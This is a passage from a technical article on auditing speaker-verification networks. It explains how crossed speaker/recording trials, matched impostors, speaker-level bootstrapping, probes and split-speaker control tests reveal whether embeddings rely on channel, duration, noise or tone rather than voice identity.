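| Channel | Reject | Reject |
| Session | Reject | Reject |

The first two rows match a distinction Yang and colleagues take from the phonetician Francis Nolan, between the limits anatomy places on a voice and the choices a speaker makes. Both can change over time. Ageing affects the vocal folds and vocal tract, and the vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts shifted towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. A bank that accepts anatomy and habit as cues therefore needs to test recordings made years apart.

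Accent is stable for most adults but shared by millions of people, so it can help to rule out a caller but does little to confirm a caller's identity. Emotion is unsuitable as a cue to identity because it changes pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality from one call to the next. Duration affects how reliable a score is, but two clips of equal length are no more likely to come from one person than two of different lengths.

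To apply these verdicts, an auditor has to build trials that separate the cues, because they cannot assign each part of an embedding to one cue. Joint factor analysis, which predates neural embeddings, modelled speaker and channel in separate sets of numbers, but researchers found that the channel numbers still helped to tell speakers apart.

### Crossing speaker with recording

To get trials in which voice and channel support opposite answers, an auditor crosses two factors: whether the speaker is the same, and whether the recording is the same. Here are made-up scores for five trials of each kind:

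| | Same recording | Different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33 |
| Different speakers | 0.68, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.17, 0.11, 0.05 |

An ordinary trial list has few or no pairs of different speakers from the same recording. VoxCeleb, for example, takes the speech of one celebrity from each video. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Huh, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points out that most negative pairs in the VoxCeleb training data therefore come from different videos, and a system might use the surroundings as a shortcut.

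The EER on the made-up scores depends on which pairs go into the list:

| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Different recordings | 0% |
| Different recordings | Different recordings | 0% |
| Same recording | Same recording | 0% |
| Different recordings | Same recording | 60% |

The network looks perfect on the ordinary list in the first row. It still looks perfect in the second row, where the auditor has removed the easy same-speaker pairs that share a recording. The problem appears only in the last row, where voice and recording always conflict. There, at a threshold of 0.50, the network rejects three of the five same-speaker pairs and accepts three of the five different-speaker pairs.

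The third row shows that the network does use the voice, since it makes no errors when every pair shares a recording. On average, sharing a speaker raises the score by 0.30 and sharing a recording raises it by 0.35, so the recording has more effect when the two conflict. A bank that set its threshold at 0.32 would see no errors on the ordinary list, but it would accept all five impostors who share a recording with the customer.

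Huh, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *VoxSRC 2022*, ran a real version of this test as part of an annual speaker recognition competition. They took pairs of different speakers from the same audio file, using a collection of debates, talk shows and news programmes, and left out overlapping speech and segments shorter than 1.5 seconds. They also made harder same-speaker pairs by choosing videos in which the speaker's face looked much older in one than in the other. The table gives the EERs of their baseline network and the two best entries:

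| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | Baseline | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.47% | 0.90% | 0.65% |
| Ordinary | Same audio file | 3.25% | 1.35% | 1.15% |
| Large age gap | Ordinary | 4.50% | 1.33% | 1.18% |
| Large age gap | Same audio file | 9.27% | 2.07% | 2.28% |

Using impostors from the same audio file more than doubled the baseline's EER and raised the EERs of the best entries by at least half, as expected if all three systems relied partly on the channel. Other causes may have contributed, because guests on one programme often share a language and a topic, and these impostors came from a different collection than the ordinary ones. The errors are also far below those of a network that mostly compares rooms.

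Two clips from one recording share a microphone, a room, a day and often a subject, so this design cannot separate those cues. To find out which one matters, an auditor can record the same people through two microphones at once, or through one microphone on two days.

### Matching the impostors

Impostors who differ from the target in sex or accent are easy to reject. How many of them a list contains therefore affects the error rate even if the network stays the same. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, write this as a weighted average:

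false-acceptance rate = ρ × rate for different-sex pairs + (1 − ρ) × rate for same-sex pairs

Here ρ is the share of different-speaker pairs in which the sexes differ. If a network wrongly accepts 1% of different-sex pairs and 9% of same-sex pairs, its false-acceptance rate is 5% on a list with equal numbers of each and 9% on a list of only same-sex pairs.

VoxCeleb1-H (H for "hard") removes the easy impostors by including only pairs of the same sex and nationality, taken from 18 groups of at least five people. *VoxCeleb2* introduced the list with 552,536 pairs and reported an EER of 7.33%, compared with 4.42% for the same network on random pairs from the same speakers. The version that Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues (2025) used in *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* has 550,894 trials and 1,190 speakers. Nationality is only a rough substitute for accent, but it is the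 label VoxCeleb provides.

Matching impostors leaves the same-speaker pairs unchanged. *VoxSRC 2019* (2019) reports that about 10% of trials in the VoxCeleb test sets compare two parts of one video, and that the organisers planned to drop such trials from later competitions. Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022), in *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, found that these trials made up 12% of the same-speaker pairs in VoxCeleb1-H overall, and between 8.5% and 17% depending on nationality.

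Hutiri and colleagues built a trial list in which the two clips in each same-speaker pair come from different recordings. For each speaker, their algorithm draws a fixed number of pairs at random from all such pairs, then adds the same number of pairs with other speakers of the same sex and nationality. With the threshold set to accept 1% of impostors, a network that missed 5% of same-speaker pairs on VoxCeleb1-H missed 15% on the new list.

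The shared recordings can explain only a small part of that increase. Even if the network never missed a pair from the same recording, removing 12% of the pairs would raise the miss rate at a fixed threshold from 5% to 5 / 0.88 = 5.7%. The new list also had different impostor pairs, fewer nationalities and the same number of pairs for every speaker, and these changes probably explain most of the increase. An auditor could measure the effect of shared recordings by removing those pairs and changing nothing else.

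*Cross-Age Speaker Verification* (2022) combines several of these controls. In its test list, same-speaker pairs come from different video segments with large age gaps, and impostor pairs share the same nationality and sex. By comparison, the average age gap in the VoxCeleb1 test set is only about three years.

#### Did the kinship study control for shared recordings?

Mishra and Kinnunen tested whether speaker embeddings can identify relatives. Family resemblance between voices is a legitimate cue in kinship verification, but it can cause false acceptances in speaker verification. Relatives might also appear in the same interview or home video more often than strangers do, so a network could seem to detect kinship when it is matching room acoustics.

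The study used 6,056 YouTube recordings of 592 public figures, keeping only clear English speech from single speakers. For each pair of relatives or pair of recordings of one person, the researchers sampled ten pairs of unrelated people with the same combination of sexes and the same age difference. They then checked whether differences in any of five simple measures could separate related from unrelated pairs. The measures were age, noise level, duration of active speech, share of energy from speech, and an automatic rating of how speech-like the recording was. All five had equal error rates near chance.

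The study only partly controlled for shared recording conditions. The check on noise level makes a crude shortcut less likely, but two recordings can be equally noisy and come from different rooms, and the researchers describe no matching by video, microphone or room. In speaker verification, the EER of the network ReDimNet was 9.83% with relatives as impostors and 5.26% with unrelated impostors. There is some doubt about the cause of this difference, because shared recordings would raise the EER for relatives, as similar voices would. When the task was to tell relatives from strangers, without any same-speaker pairs, ReDimNet's EER was 39.7%, so any room cue was too weak or too rare to make that task easy. Comparing relatives recorded together with relatives recorded apart would show whether shared recordings affected the results.

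### Two benchmarks from 2026

Shangguan and colleagues assembled OpenSVBench (October 2026) from 16 public collections. Its 26 sets of trials fall into 11 groups of conditions and contain 9,150,366 trials, of which 1,104,504 are same-speaker pairs. Each set is an official test list, an official list filtered by condition, or a new list. To keep the largest sets from dominating, the overall score averages equal error rates within each collection, then across the collections in a group, then across the groups.

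Across the 18 systems tested, the groups with the highest average EER were changes of genre (27.36%) and accent and dialect (24.76%). Channel and device, short clips, overlapping speech and distance all averaged between 15% and 18%. These figures do not show what caused the errors. The genre group, for example, comes from a single Chinese collection, on which two systems from the same network family had EERs of 16.9% and 29.6%. The first was trained on Chinese speech and the second on VoxCeleb2, so unfamiliar language may explain part of the apparent difficulty with genre.

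Results on one collection may not carry over to another, even within a group. The two collections on ageing ranked the 18 systems almost identically (rank correlation 0.94). But the correlation was only 0.13 between the Chinese collection CN-Celeb and VoxCeleb1-E, the list of random VoxCeleb1 pairs, although both consist of media speech. OpenSVBench is thus useful for finding conditions in which a system fails, but less so for explaining the failure, because the researchers' rule for new lists was to pair different speakers from the same collection, not from the same recording.

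InterBias-SV, from September 2026, examines how conditions combine. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, compare the error under two conditions at once with the error one would predict by adding their separate effects:

predicted EER = EER with A + EER with B − EER with neither

The contrast is the observed EER minus the predicted EER. We can calculate it for the 2022 competition, with impostors from the same audio file as condition A and large age gaps as condition B. The baseline's predicted EER is 3.25 + 4.50 − 1.47 = 6.28%, and its observed EER was 9.27%, so the contrast is about 3 percentage points. For the two best entries it is 0.3 and 0.6 points. An auditor who tested the two conditions only separately would have underestimated the baseline's EER by a third.

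Kamel and colleagues set four requirements for interpreting a contrast. All four EERs should come from the same population and from comparable trials, each has to be measured, and the error measure has to behave sensibly over their range. The competition's trial lists are comparable by design, since each combines one of two sets of same-speaker pairs with one of two sets of different-speaker pairs.

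Their own data comprise 4,068 results from 17 experiments on 12 encoders, with about 12 million scored trials. Three experiments allow contrasts. For the seven encoders trained to recognise speakers, the average contrast was 0.3 percentage points for age and audio compression, 0.9 for emotion and noise, and 0.2 for the passage of time and compression. These averages are small, but individual contrasts for emotion and noise ranged from −5.9 to +13.9 points, so the effects of two conditions cannot simply be added for a particular system and setting.

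Another experiment is relevant to the verdict on emotion. Averaged over all 12 encoders, the EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. Speakers were harder to recognise from fearful speech even without a mismatch, and the mismatch appears to have raised the error rate further. However, the matched and mismatched tests had different numbers of trials, and five of the encoders had not been trained for speaker verification.

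Kamel and colleagues are candid about the limits of their data:

- The published file gives no list of trials and no individual scores, so nobody can check from it whether the trials were comparable.
- For some results, it is uncertain which trained network produced them.
- The researchers did not check whether the encoders had seen the test speakers in training.
- The same speakers recur across conditions, so the contrasts are not independent, and the reported standard deviations are not confidence intervals.

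These problems make InterBias-SV more valuable for its method than for its numbers.

### Uncertainty across speakers

A list of a million trials may contain only a few dozen speakers, and trials that share a speaker tend to succeed or fail together. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of four generations of systems in which some speakers remained difficult for all four. Treating every trial as independent therefore makes a result look much more precise than it is.

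Suppose a test has 20 speakers with 500 same-speaker pairs each, and the system rejects every pair from one speaker and none from the others. The miss rate is 5%. If the 10,000 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.6% to 5.4%. But the result depends entirely on whether the sample included that speaker or someone like them.

Resampling by speaker, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account:

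1. Draw speakers at random from the test until there are as many as before, allowing the same speaker to come up more than once.
2. Weight each same-speaker trial by the number of times its speaker came up. Weight each different-speaker trial by the product of the two speakers' counts.
3. Compute the EER, or any other error rate, from the weighted trials.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

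In the example, the difficult speaker is missing from 36% of the draws, and the interval runs from 0% to 15%. To compare two systems, or ordinary and crossed lists of the same speakers, the auditor uses the same draws for both and computes the difference for each draw. With very few speakers, even this interval is unreliable, and the only remedy is to record more people.

Shangguan and colleagues resampled their 11 groups of conditions 10,000 times, and the leading system stayed first in 84.3% of the draws. This shows that its lead does not depend much on which conditions the benchmark includes, but it does not show whether the lead would hold for other speakers.

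Hutiri and colleagues kept the same speakers and changed only the random pairing of clips. With 50 different-speaker pairs per speaker, the worst of five lists for Canadian speakers had a minimum detection cost 30% higher than the best. Results varied least for the 215 British speakers and most for the 26 Indian speakers. Hutiri and colleagues recommend at least 500 different-speaker pairs per speaker. Using more pairs reduces the variation caused by random pairing, but 26 people are still too few to represent a country. The study did not examine how many speakers a test needs.

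### Speakers seen in pre-training

A network may do well on test speakers because it has already trained on them. It may even have learned which rooms or microphones go with which person, a shortcut that helps in the test but not with new customers. Splitting the recordings at random does not prevent this, so all recordings of a speaker have to go on the same side of the split, and in a kinship test so do all members of a family. Earlier studies of the kinship collection used the same people in training and test data. Mishra and Kinnunen separated the families and also removed everyone who appears in VoxCeleb, because the networks they tested had trained on it.

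When speakers are named, an auditor can check for overlap by comparing lists of names. VoxCeleb2 used this method to keep VoxCeleb1's speakers out of its training set. It also looked for videos uploaded twice under different URLs by searching for clips of the same speaker with nearly identical embeddings. A similar search between training and test data can find reused recordings. It also helps with crossed trials, where two clips that supposedly come from different recordings could come from duplicates of the same one. The search will not reliably find a known speaker in a new recording.

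Many released systems have no complete list of their training data. For four of the 18 systems in OpenSVBench, the listed training data includes VoxCeleb1. The VoxCeleb1-E and VoxCeleb1-H trial lists draw on the whole of VoxCeleb1, so these four systems have probably trained on many of the speakers in them.

Shangguan and colleagues looked for signs of such an advantage by comparing results across collections. The 14 systems trained on VoxCeleb data had an average EER of 2.24% on VoxCeleb media speech and 16.09% on CN-Celeb. Familiar speakers can explain only part of this gap, because most of these systems had trained only on VoxCeleb2, which excludes the test speakers. Familiar language and recording style, or an easier test, could also produce it. When the researchers removed all VoxCeleb trials, the overall EERs of the top three systems rose by only about half a percentage point each,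 so familiarity with VoxCeleb does not explain their high rank. It could still affect results for individual speakers or trial lists. If an auditor cannot find out whom a system was trained on, the safest test uses new recordings of people whose voices are not publicly available.

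## Probing an embedding and checking whether its scores depend on what it holds

An auditor would need a great many recordings to build crossed trials for every cue that might matter. Probes need only embeddings and labels, so they can help the auditor decide which cues to test with crossed trials.

### Running a probe

1. Freeze the network and compute an embedding for every recording.
2. Choose a property and label every recording with it.
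3. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set that have no speakers in common.
4. Train a simple predictor on the training embeddings, such as a linear regression for pitch or a linear classifier for the type of phone.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test set and compare it with a control.

Suppose Anna always talks fast and Ben always talks slowly. If both are in the training set, a probe for speech rate can learn to predict "fast" from Anna's timbre. It will then do well on new recordings of Anna and Ben, even if the embeddings contain nothing about rate, but fail on speakers outside the training set. Step 3 guards against this.

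The simplest control is to always guess the most common answer. A more demanding control is to repeat the probing on embeddings from an untrained copy of the network, because some properties of the sound survive almost any processing.

### Early probes of speaker embeddings

Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, used eight probes on three kinds of embedding: i-vectors; d-vectors, which average a network's output over time; and s-vectors, which take the final state of a network that processes the speech in order. The paper went online in December 2025 but dates from Interspeech 2017, and the embeddings are of that period. The 106 test speakers each read the same 30 sentences.

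| Property | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 106 | i-vectors best, s-vectors worst |
| Sentence | 30 | Close to 100% for i- and s-vectors, nearly 95% for d-vectors |
| Words present | 2 for each of 147 words | s-vectors best at larger sizes; d-vectors fail |
| Order of two joined clips | 2 | s-vectors near 100%, d-vectors at chance |
| Length | 4 | i- and s-vectors better than d-vectors |
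| Phone used for recording | 6 | All well above the 16.7% expected by chance |
| Sex | 2 | All above 97% |
| Speaking rate | 3 | i-vectors 90%, d-vectors 95%, s-vectors 77% |

The s-vector network was also trained to predict the sentence, which partly explains why it retains text well. Wang and colleagues do not report using different speakers for the probe's training and test clips. If some people used only some of the phones, the probe could have identified a phone partly from its user's voice.

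#### Could speaker identity explain the session result?

In *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-Related Tasks*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested four neural embeddings, including ECAPA-TDNN, by using a probe to identify which of 232 recordings a clip came from. Accuracy was highest with embeddings from the ResNetSE-34 network, at 86.21%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. They conclude that the embeddings hold a good deal of information about the recording session, such as the room and the device.

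The recordings came from the test set of VoxConverse, a collection of debates, talk shows and similar YouTube videos. Its videos have 6.5 speakers each on average (Chung, Huh and colleagues, 2020, *Spot the conversation*), which makes about 1,500 combinations of speaker and video. If nobody appeared in two videos, a probe that recognised every speaker could identify the right video every time without using any information about rooms or microphones. Speaker identity alone could therefore explain the whole 86.21%, unless a large share of the clips came from people who appear in several videos. Zhao and colleagues describe no split that would rule out this explanation.

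Session accuracy may not have depended only on speaker identity. ResNetSE-34 had higher session accuracy than ECAPA-TDNN, even though it was worse at speaker verification, with an EER of 1.49% compared with 0.89%. But this is weak evidence, because both networks recognise speakers very well.

A better test would train the probe on some of the speakers in each video and test it on the others. Recognising a speaker would then not help, and any accuracy above chance would have to come from something the speakers in a video share, such as the room, the microphone, the broadcaster's processing or the language.

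Another way is to use people who recorded many times. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) did this with 62 speakers and 828 sessions. X-vectors are embeddings from a network trained to classify speakers. A probe using only speaker identity would have to guess among about 13 sessions and would pick the right one around 7% of the time. The actual accuracy was about 45%, which identity can't account for, and most errors were other sessions of the right speaker.

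Even this figure may be too high as a measure of channel information. Raj and colleagues made four versions of each recording, three of them with added noise, music or babble, and trained the probe on 90% of the clips. They don't mention keeping all versions of a recording on the same side of the split. If the split was random, nearly every test clip would have had another version in the training set, and the probe could have recognised the utterance rather than the channel. The later section on positive pairs from one recording covers the Speaker-to-Recording Ratio, which measures the balance between speaker and recording.

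Zhao and colleagues also found that probes identified which of 11 types of scene a clip came from, such as drama or vlog, less than 40% of the time. They take this to mean that the embeddings contain little information about scenes. The result is weaker evidence that they contain little information about rooms, since vlogs are recorded in thousands of different rooms.

### Pitch and voice quality, but little rhythm

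*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study for an auditor. It examines the scoring of voice clones and tests seven networks, from the older GE2E and X-vector models to ones built on WavLM, a large pretrained speech model.

For the probes they combined 42 speakers from two studio collections, ARCTIC and L2-ARCTIC, with 1,172 readers of audiobooks. They measured 11 properties of each recording and predicted them from the embedding by lasso regression, a linear regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The score is the coefficient of determination:

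r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

The r² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. If speech rates have a standard deviation of 1 syllable per second and the predictions are typically off by 0.9, r² is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. So a low r² means the embedding hardly narrows down the property.

The embeddings encoded mean pitch well, along with three measures of voice quality: shimmer (small irregularities in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next), the ratio of harmonic sound to noise, and the balance between low and high frequencies. They encoded speech rate, the lengths of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and the variation in pitch and loudness poorly. X-vectors held more of this dynamic information than newer networks that are better at verification. The embeddings also encoded the duration of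 the file, which has nothing to do with who is speaking.

Carbonneau and colleagues kept each speaker in a single fold when choosing the regression's settings. They then refitted it on all the data before making the predictions they scored, so the published values may be slightly too high. Correcting for this would strengthen the finding about speech rate. A random forest, which can capture nonlinear relations, gave comparable results, so the probe's linear form probably doesn't explain the finding either.

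Wang and colleagues measured 77% to 95% for speaking rate, but they used recordings stretched or compressed to half and one and a half times the original speed. Those differences in speed are far larger than the ones between ordinary talkers, and the processing may leave traces of its own. Carbonneau and colleagues used natural speech, which may explain why their results differ.

Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMbo-SV*, found a similar pattern in a more recent encoder, which has an EER of 0.34% on VoxCeleb1-O. Given two recordings that differed clearly in some property, the probe classified which had the higher value, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. It was trained and tested on different speakers. Its accuracy was 90.5% for mean pitch and 88% for breathiness, but only 60% for speaking rate. It also reached 80% for the ratio of speech to background noise, so even this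 very accurate encoder holds information about recording conditions.

If the embedding contains little information about rhythm, the cosine between two embeddings can't depend much on rhythm. Shuffling a recording in time, described in the next section, tests this dependence more directly.

### Splitting one speaker in two

Researchers who evaluate voice clones often report an equal error rate (EER), and they want it to be high. They compare scores for pairs of genuine recordings with scores for pairs containing a genuine recording and a clone. The EER is 50% if the network can't distinguish the clone from the original speaker and 0% if it always can.

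Carbonneau and colleagues used this comparison to test the network itself, without any cloned speech. They randomly divided one speaker's genuine recordings into two groups and treated one group as if it were cloned. Since both groups come from the same person, the EER should be 50%, and it averaged 50% or 51% for all seven networks. They then divided or altered the recordings in ways unrelated to identity. An EER well below 50% in these tests shows that the network's scores depend on something other than identity.

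Consider ten made-up scores, all for pairs of recordings by one person:

- Both recordings long: 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69
- One long, one short: 0.81, 0.75, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61

Two of the five long pairs score below a threshold of 0.745 and two of the five mixed pairs score above it, so the EER is 40%. The network gives slightly higher similarity scores to two long recordings than to a long and a short one.

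When Carbonneau and colleagues sorted each speaker's recordings by duration, the EER fell to between 30% and 39%. For the other tests they compared clean recordings with altered copies of the same utterances. They added white noise at several levels: at 40 decibels the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, at 20 decibels 100 times, and at 0 decibels they are equal. They also changed the tone with a common filter. The table gives the average EERs for four of the seven networks:

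| Difference between the two groups | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM Large + ECAPA-TDNN | X-vector | GE2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Short or long | 34% | 33% | 30% | 34% |
| Noise at 40 dB | 47% | 48% | 45% | 42% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 34% | 38% | 21% | 15% |
| Noise at 0 dB | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Treble boosted (emphasis) | 47% | 43% | 47% | 7% |
| Treble cut (de-emphasis) | 38% | 32% | 28% | 1% |

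Across all seven networks, noise at 20 decibels gave EERs from 15% to 38%. The emphasis filter subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. This nearly cancels the lowest frequencies, so the highest become about 36 decibels stronger relative to them. De-emphasis does the reverse. Carbonneau and colleagues state that neither filter changes who a listener thinks is speaking, but they report no listening test. With the GE2E network, de-emphasis alone made a speaker's filtered recordings almost perfectly separable from the same speaker's unfiltered ones.

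These results matter for ranking cloning systems, because a system that produces shorter sentences or a brighter tone gets a worse score for reasons unrelated to the voice. A system can also lose points for producing cleaner audio than the users' samples, if the users recorded them on cheap equipment. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend having the system speak the same sentences as the genuine recordings, which keeps the durations similar, and measuring the noise level in both the generated and genuine audio.

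The consequences for a bank are less clear. The test doesn't quite establish Carbonneau and colleagues' claim that, with heavy noise, all the networks classify the noisy copies as a different person. Suppose that clean pairs score between 0.80 and 0.90, and pairs with one noisy recording score between 0.70 and 0.79. The ranges don't overlap, so the EER is 0%, but a bank with a threshold of 0.50 would accept every pair. The control test is sensitive because one person's studio recordings are so alike that even a small shift stands out. To find out whether the shift causes errors, the auditor has to add impostors and use the deployed system's threshold.

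#### Re-equalisation

If a difference in tone lowers the EER, removing it should bring the EER back to 50%. Carbonneau and colleagues did this by estimating how much power the genuine recordings have at each frequency, S_rr(f), and how much the altered ones have, S_xx(f). The correcting filter has the gain G(f), where

|G(f)|² = S_rr(f) / S_xx(f)

If the altered recordings have four times as much power as they should in some band, |G|² is 1/4 there, and the filter halves the amplitude. A 16-band equaliser approximates this curve.

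After re-equalisation, the EER was 49% or 50% for six of the networks, including GE2E. It was 44% or 45% for the largest WavLM model, so the correction left something that this network still detects. For the other networks, the return to about 50% is good evidence that the spectral balance was the cue, since an unrelated side effect of the filtering would probably have remained after the correction.

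The method could make a poor clone look better than it is, because the average spectrum reflects the speaker's vocal tract as well as the equipment. In the control test, both groups contain the same speech, so the correction can only remove the filter. With a clone, it may also correct a timbre that the system got wrong. An evaluator could check for this by re-equalising recordings of a different person to match the target. If the EER rises noticeably, the correction is removing part of the voice.

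### From encoded to used

Together, the regression and the control test show how an auditor can first check whether an embedding encodes a property and then whether the scores depend on it. The regression showed that one can predict a recording's duration from the embedding. In the control test, the speaker stayed the same while the duration differed, and the scores differed too.

The evidence is stronger for noise and tone than for duration. The researchers changed only the noise or tone of the same utterances, but for duration they sorted different recordings by length. Longer recordings contain different sentences and a wider range of speech sounds, either of which could have affected the scores. Their embeddings may also be more precise, in which case two long recordings would score higher than a long and a short one even if no direction of the embedding represented duration.

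An auditor can distinguish these explanations by swapping the roles of the two groups. If the embedding places short recordings in a separate region, the EER will be below 50% whichever group is treated as genuine. If short recordings only give noisier embeddings, pairs of short recordings will score lowest, and the EER will rise above 50% when the short group is treated as genuine. Cutting the same recordings to different lengths would also remove most of the difference in content.

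Baali and colleagues used a different method to test whether a system uses the properties its embeddings encode. Their system compares two recordings in two ways: a small network computes a score from the embeddings, and a language model writes a report that ends in a verdict. They took the direction in which each probe read its property and calculated how strongly each decision would respond to a tiny step in that direction, compared with steps in 200 random directions.

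The small network's decision depended noticeably only on the range and standard deviation of pitch, even though mean pitch was the best-encoded property. Given the same pair of embeddings, the language model reached a verdict that depended noticeably on all 14 encoded properties, including the noise measures. An auditor therefore has to test the whole system, including whatever processes the embeddings, because a result for the encoder alone may not carry over.

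Baali and colleagues describe this only as a sensitivity analysis. It changes the embedding rather than the recording, and a real change in someone's pitch might move the embedding in a different direction. The analysis is useful for choosing which interventions to try on actual audio.

### A separate measure of rhythm

Because speaker embeddings hold so little about rhythm, a clone with the wrong rhythm can still score well. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, the Unit Duration Distribution Distance (U3D):

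1. A pretrained speech model, HuBERT, divides speech into short units, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into groups that roughly match types of speech sound, plus silence.
2. The software cuts each recording into segments by group and lists the duration of every segment.
3. For each group, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the durations in the genuine speech and those in the clone. The average over groups is the U3D score.

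The Wasserstein distance between two lists of equal length is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. Suppose three vowels last 60, 80 and 130 milliseconds in the genuine speech and 80, 90 and 100 in the clone. Both average 90 milliseconds, so comparing averages shows no difference, even though the clone's vowel lengths vary less. The sorted entries differ by 20, 10 and 30, which gives a distance of 20 milliseconds.

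To validate the measure, Carbonneau and colleagues again randomly split individual speakers' speech in half. The average distance was 2.15 between the two halves, 18.40 between each speaker and the person with the most similar syllable rate, and 21.53 between random pairs of speakers. U3D therefore detects differences between speakers that speech rate does not capture. Results were similar when they used transcripts to locate the speech sounds, which suggests that the method does not need transcripts and can work for languages that lack the tools to align them.

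Silence contributes about two thirds of the distance between speakers with similar rates. Without it, the three averages would be 1.4, 7.7 and 11.6, so the speech sounds do distinguish speakers, but the published average mainly reflects pauses. Pausing is a real speaker habit, but if the measured silence includes the beginnings and ends of files, it may also reflect how the files were trimmed, so an evaluator should trim both sets the same way. The validation used only real people reading aloud in a neutral style, and it doesn't show how well U3D ranks cloning systems or whether it agrees with listeners.

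### Where probes mislead

A probe for one property can succeed by detecting another property that is correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* gives an example from grammar. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe can predict the category by identifying the word. In speaker models, pitch and sex are correlated in a similar way. Baali and colleagues did not analyse men and women separately, and they acknowledge that their pitch directions may partly encode sex. Running the probe within each sex would show whether they do.

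*Beyond Decodability* also describes a reverse probe, which predicts the embedding from a list of known features, then drops one feature and measures how much more of the embedding's variation goes unexplained. This puts all features on one scale and accounts for overlap between them. This method produced the earlier finding that speech sounds account for very little of the variation in the top layers of a speaker-identification model. Dropping the speaker labels left nearly all the variation in those layers unexplained. But a speaker label stands for everything that stays the same across a person's recordings. If each person used only one microphone, the reverse probe can't separate the microphone's effect from the speaker's.

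A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's embeddings. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could only get right by memorising the words. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity is much better (26.0 compared with 4.5), although the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task.

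*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a study that measured, as well as accuracy, how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the embeddings. Accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random task, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

For speaker embeddings, splitting the data by speaker already prevents a probe from scoring better by memorising people. The random control is most useful when such a split is impossible or nobody made one. In the test with six phones, for example, an auditor could randomly assign one of six labels to each recording session and use it for all clips from that session. If the probe predicts these labels on new clips from those sessions almost as well as it predicts the real phones, it is recognising sessions, and the result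 is little evidence that the embedding holds information about phones.

Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Before concluding that a property is absent, an auditor should try at least one stronger probe, as Carbonneau and colleagues did with the random forest.

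Finally, a network may encode properties that its training never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe for tense was about as accurate on these networks as on those trained on mixed tenses, at roughly 82% for two of the designs. Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on the networks trained on mixed tenses fell to 60–63%. Speaker networks built on pretrained speech models may likewise inherit information that speaker training neither added nor removed.

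### Entanglement in speech itself

Some properties remain mixed however one trains the network, because they are mixed in speech itself. In *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction*, Meza, Ferrer and Riera (2026) tried to build embeddings of prosody (the melody, loudness and timing of speech) that contained as little information as possible about the speaker or the words. They gave their networks only the pitch, the energy and a marker for whether the voice was sounding at each moment.

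Restricting the input removed much of the information about voice and sentence from the embeddings, but far from all of it. In a test with 19 synthetic voices speaking 16 sentences, a probe on these embeddings identified the voice 40% of the time and the sentence 41% of the time, compared with about 5% and 6% by chance. For WavLM, which processes the full sound, the figures were 72% and 100%.

Meza and colleagues argue that complete independence is impossible for any embedding that keeps the useful prosody, because melody varies between speakers and depends partly on the words. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the whole 40% is unavoidable. They rescaled pitch with one average for the whole training set, which leaves each voice's overall pitch in the input. Subtracting each speaker's own average would remove an easy clue to identity and keep the shape of the melody.

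Their tests also split data in a way that suits an audit. To test whether a classifier of emotion or intonation relies on the words, they removed from its training data every example that combined the test sentence with the correct answer. The classifier saw that sentence only with other answers, so relying on the words would push it towards a wrong one. On a collection of intonation patterns, classifiers that used embeddings of the full sound scored below chance, and those that used the prosodic embeddings did best. An auditor probing for rooms could likewise keep Anna in the training data for every room but the kitchen, then test on Anna in the kitchen. A probe that relied on her voice would tend to name one of the other rooms.

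Some entanglement is natural, so a probe that scores above chance does not always indicate a defect in the embedding. A speaker embedding that represents pitch and pronunciation will also contain some information about accent and emotion, and trying to remove that completely would probably damage the voice information too. A voice has little natural connection to the room or microphone, except that people may speak louder in a noisy room. There is therefore much less reason to accept an embedding from which a probe can identify the microphone for speakers who were not in the probe's training data.

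## Shuffling time to test whether a speaker model uses speech rhythm

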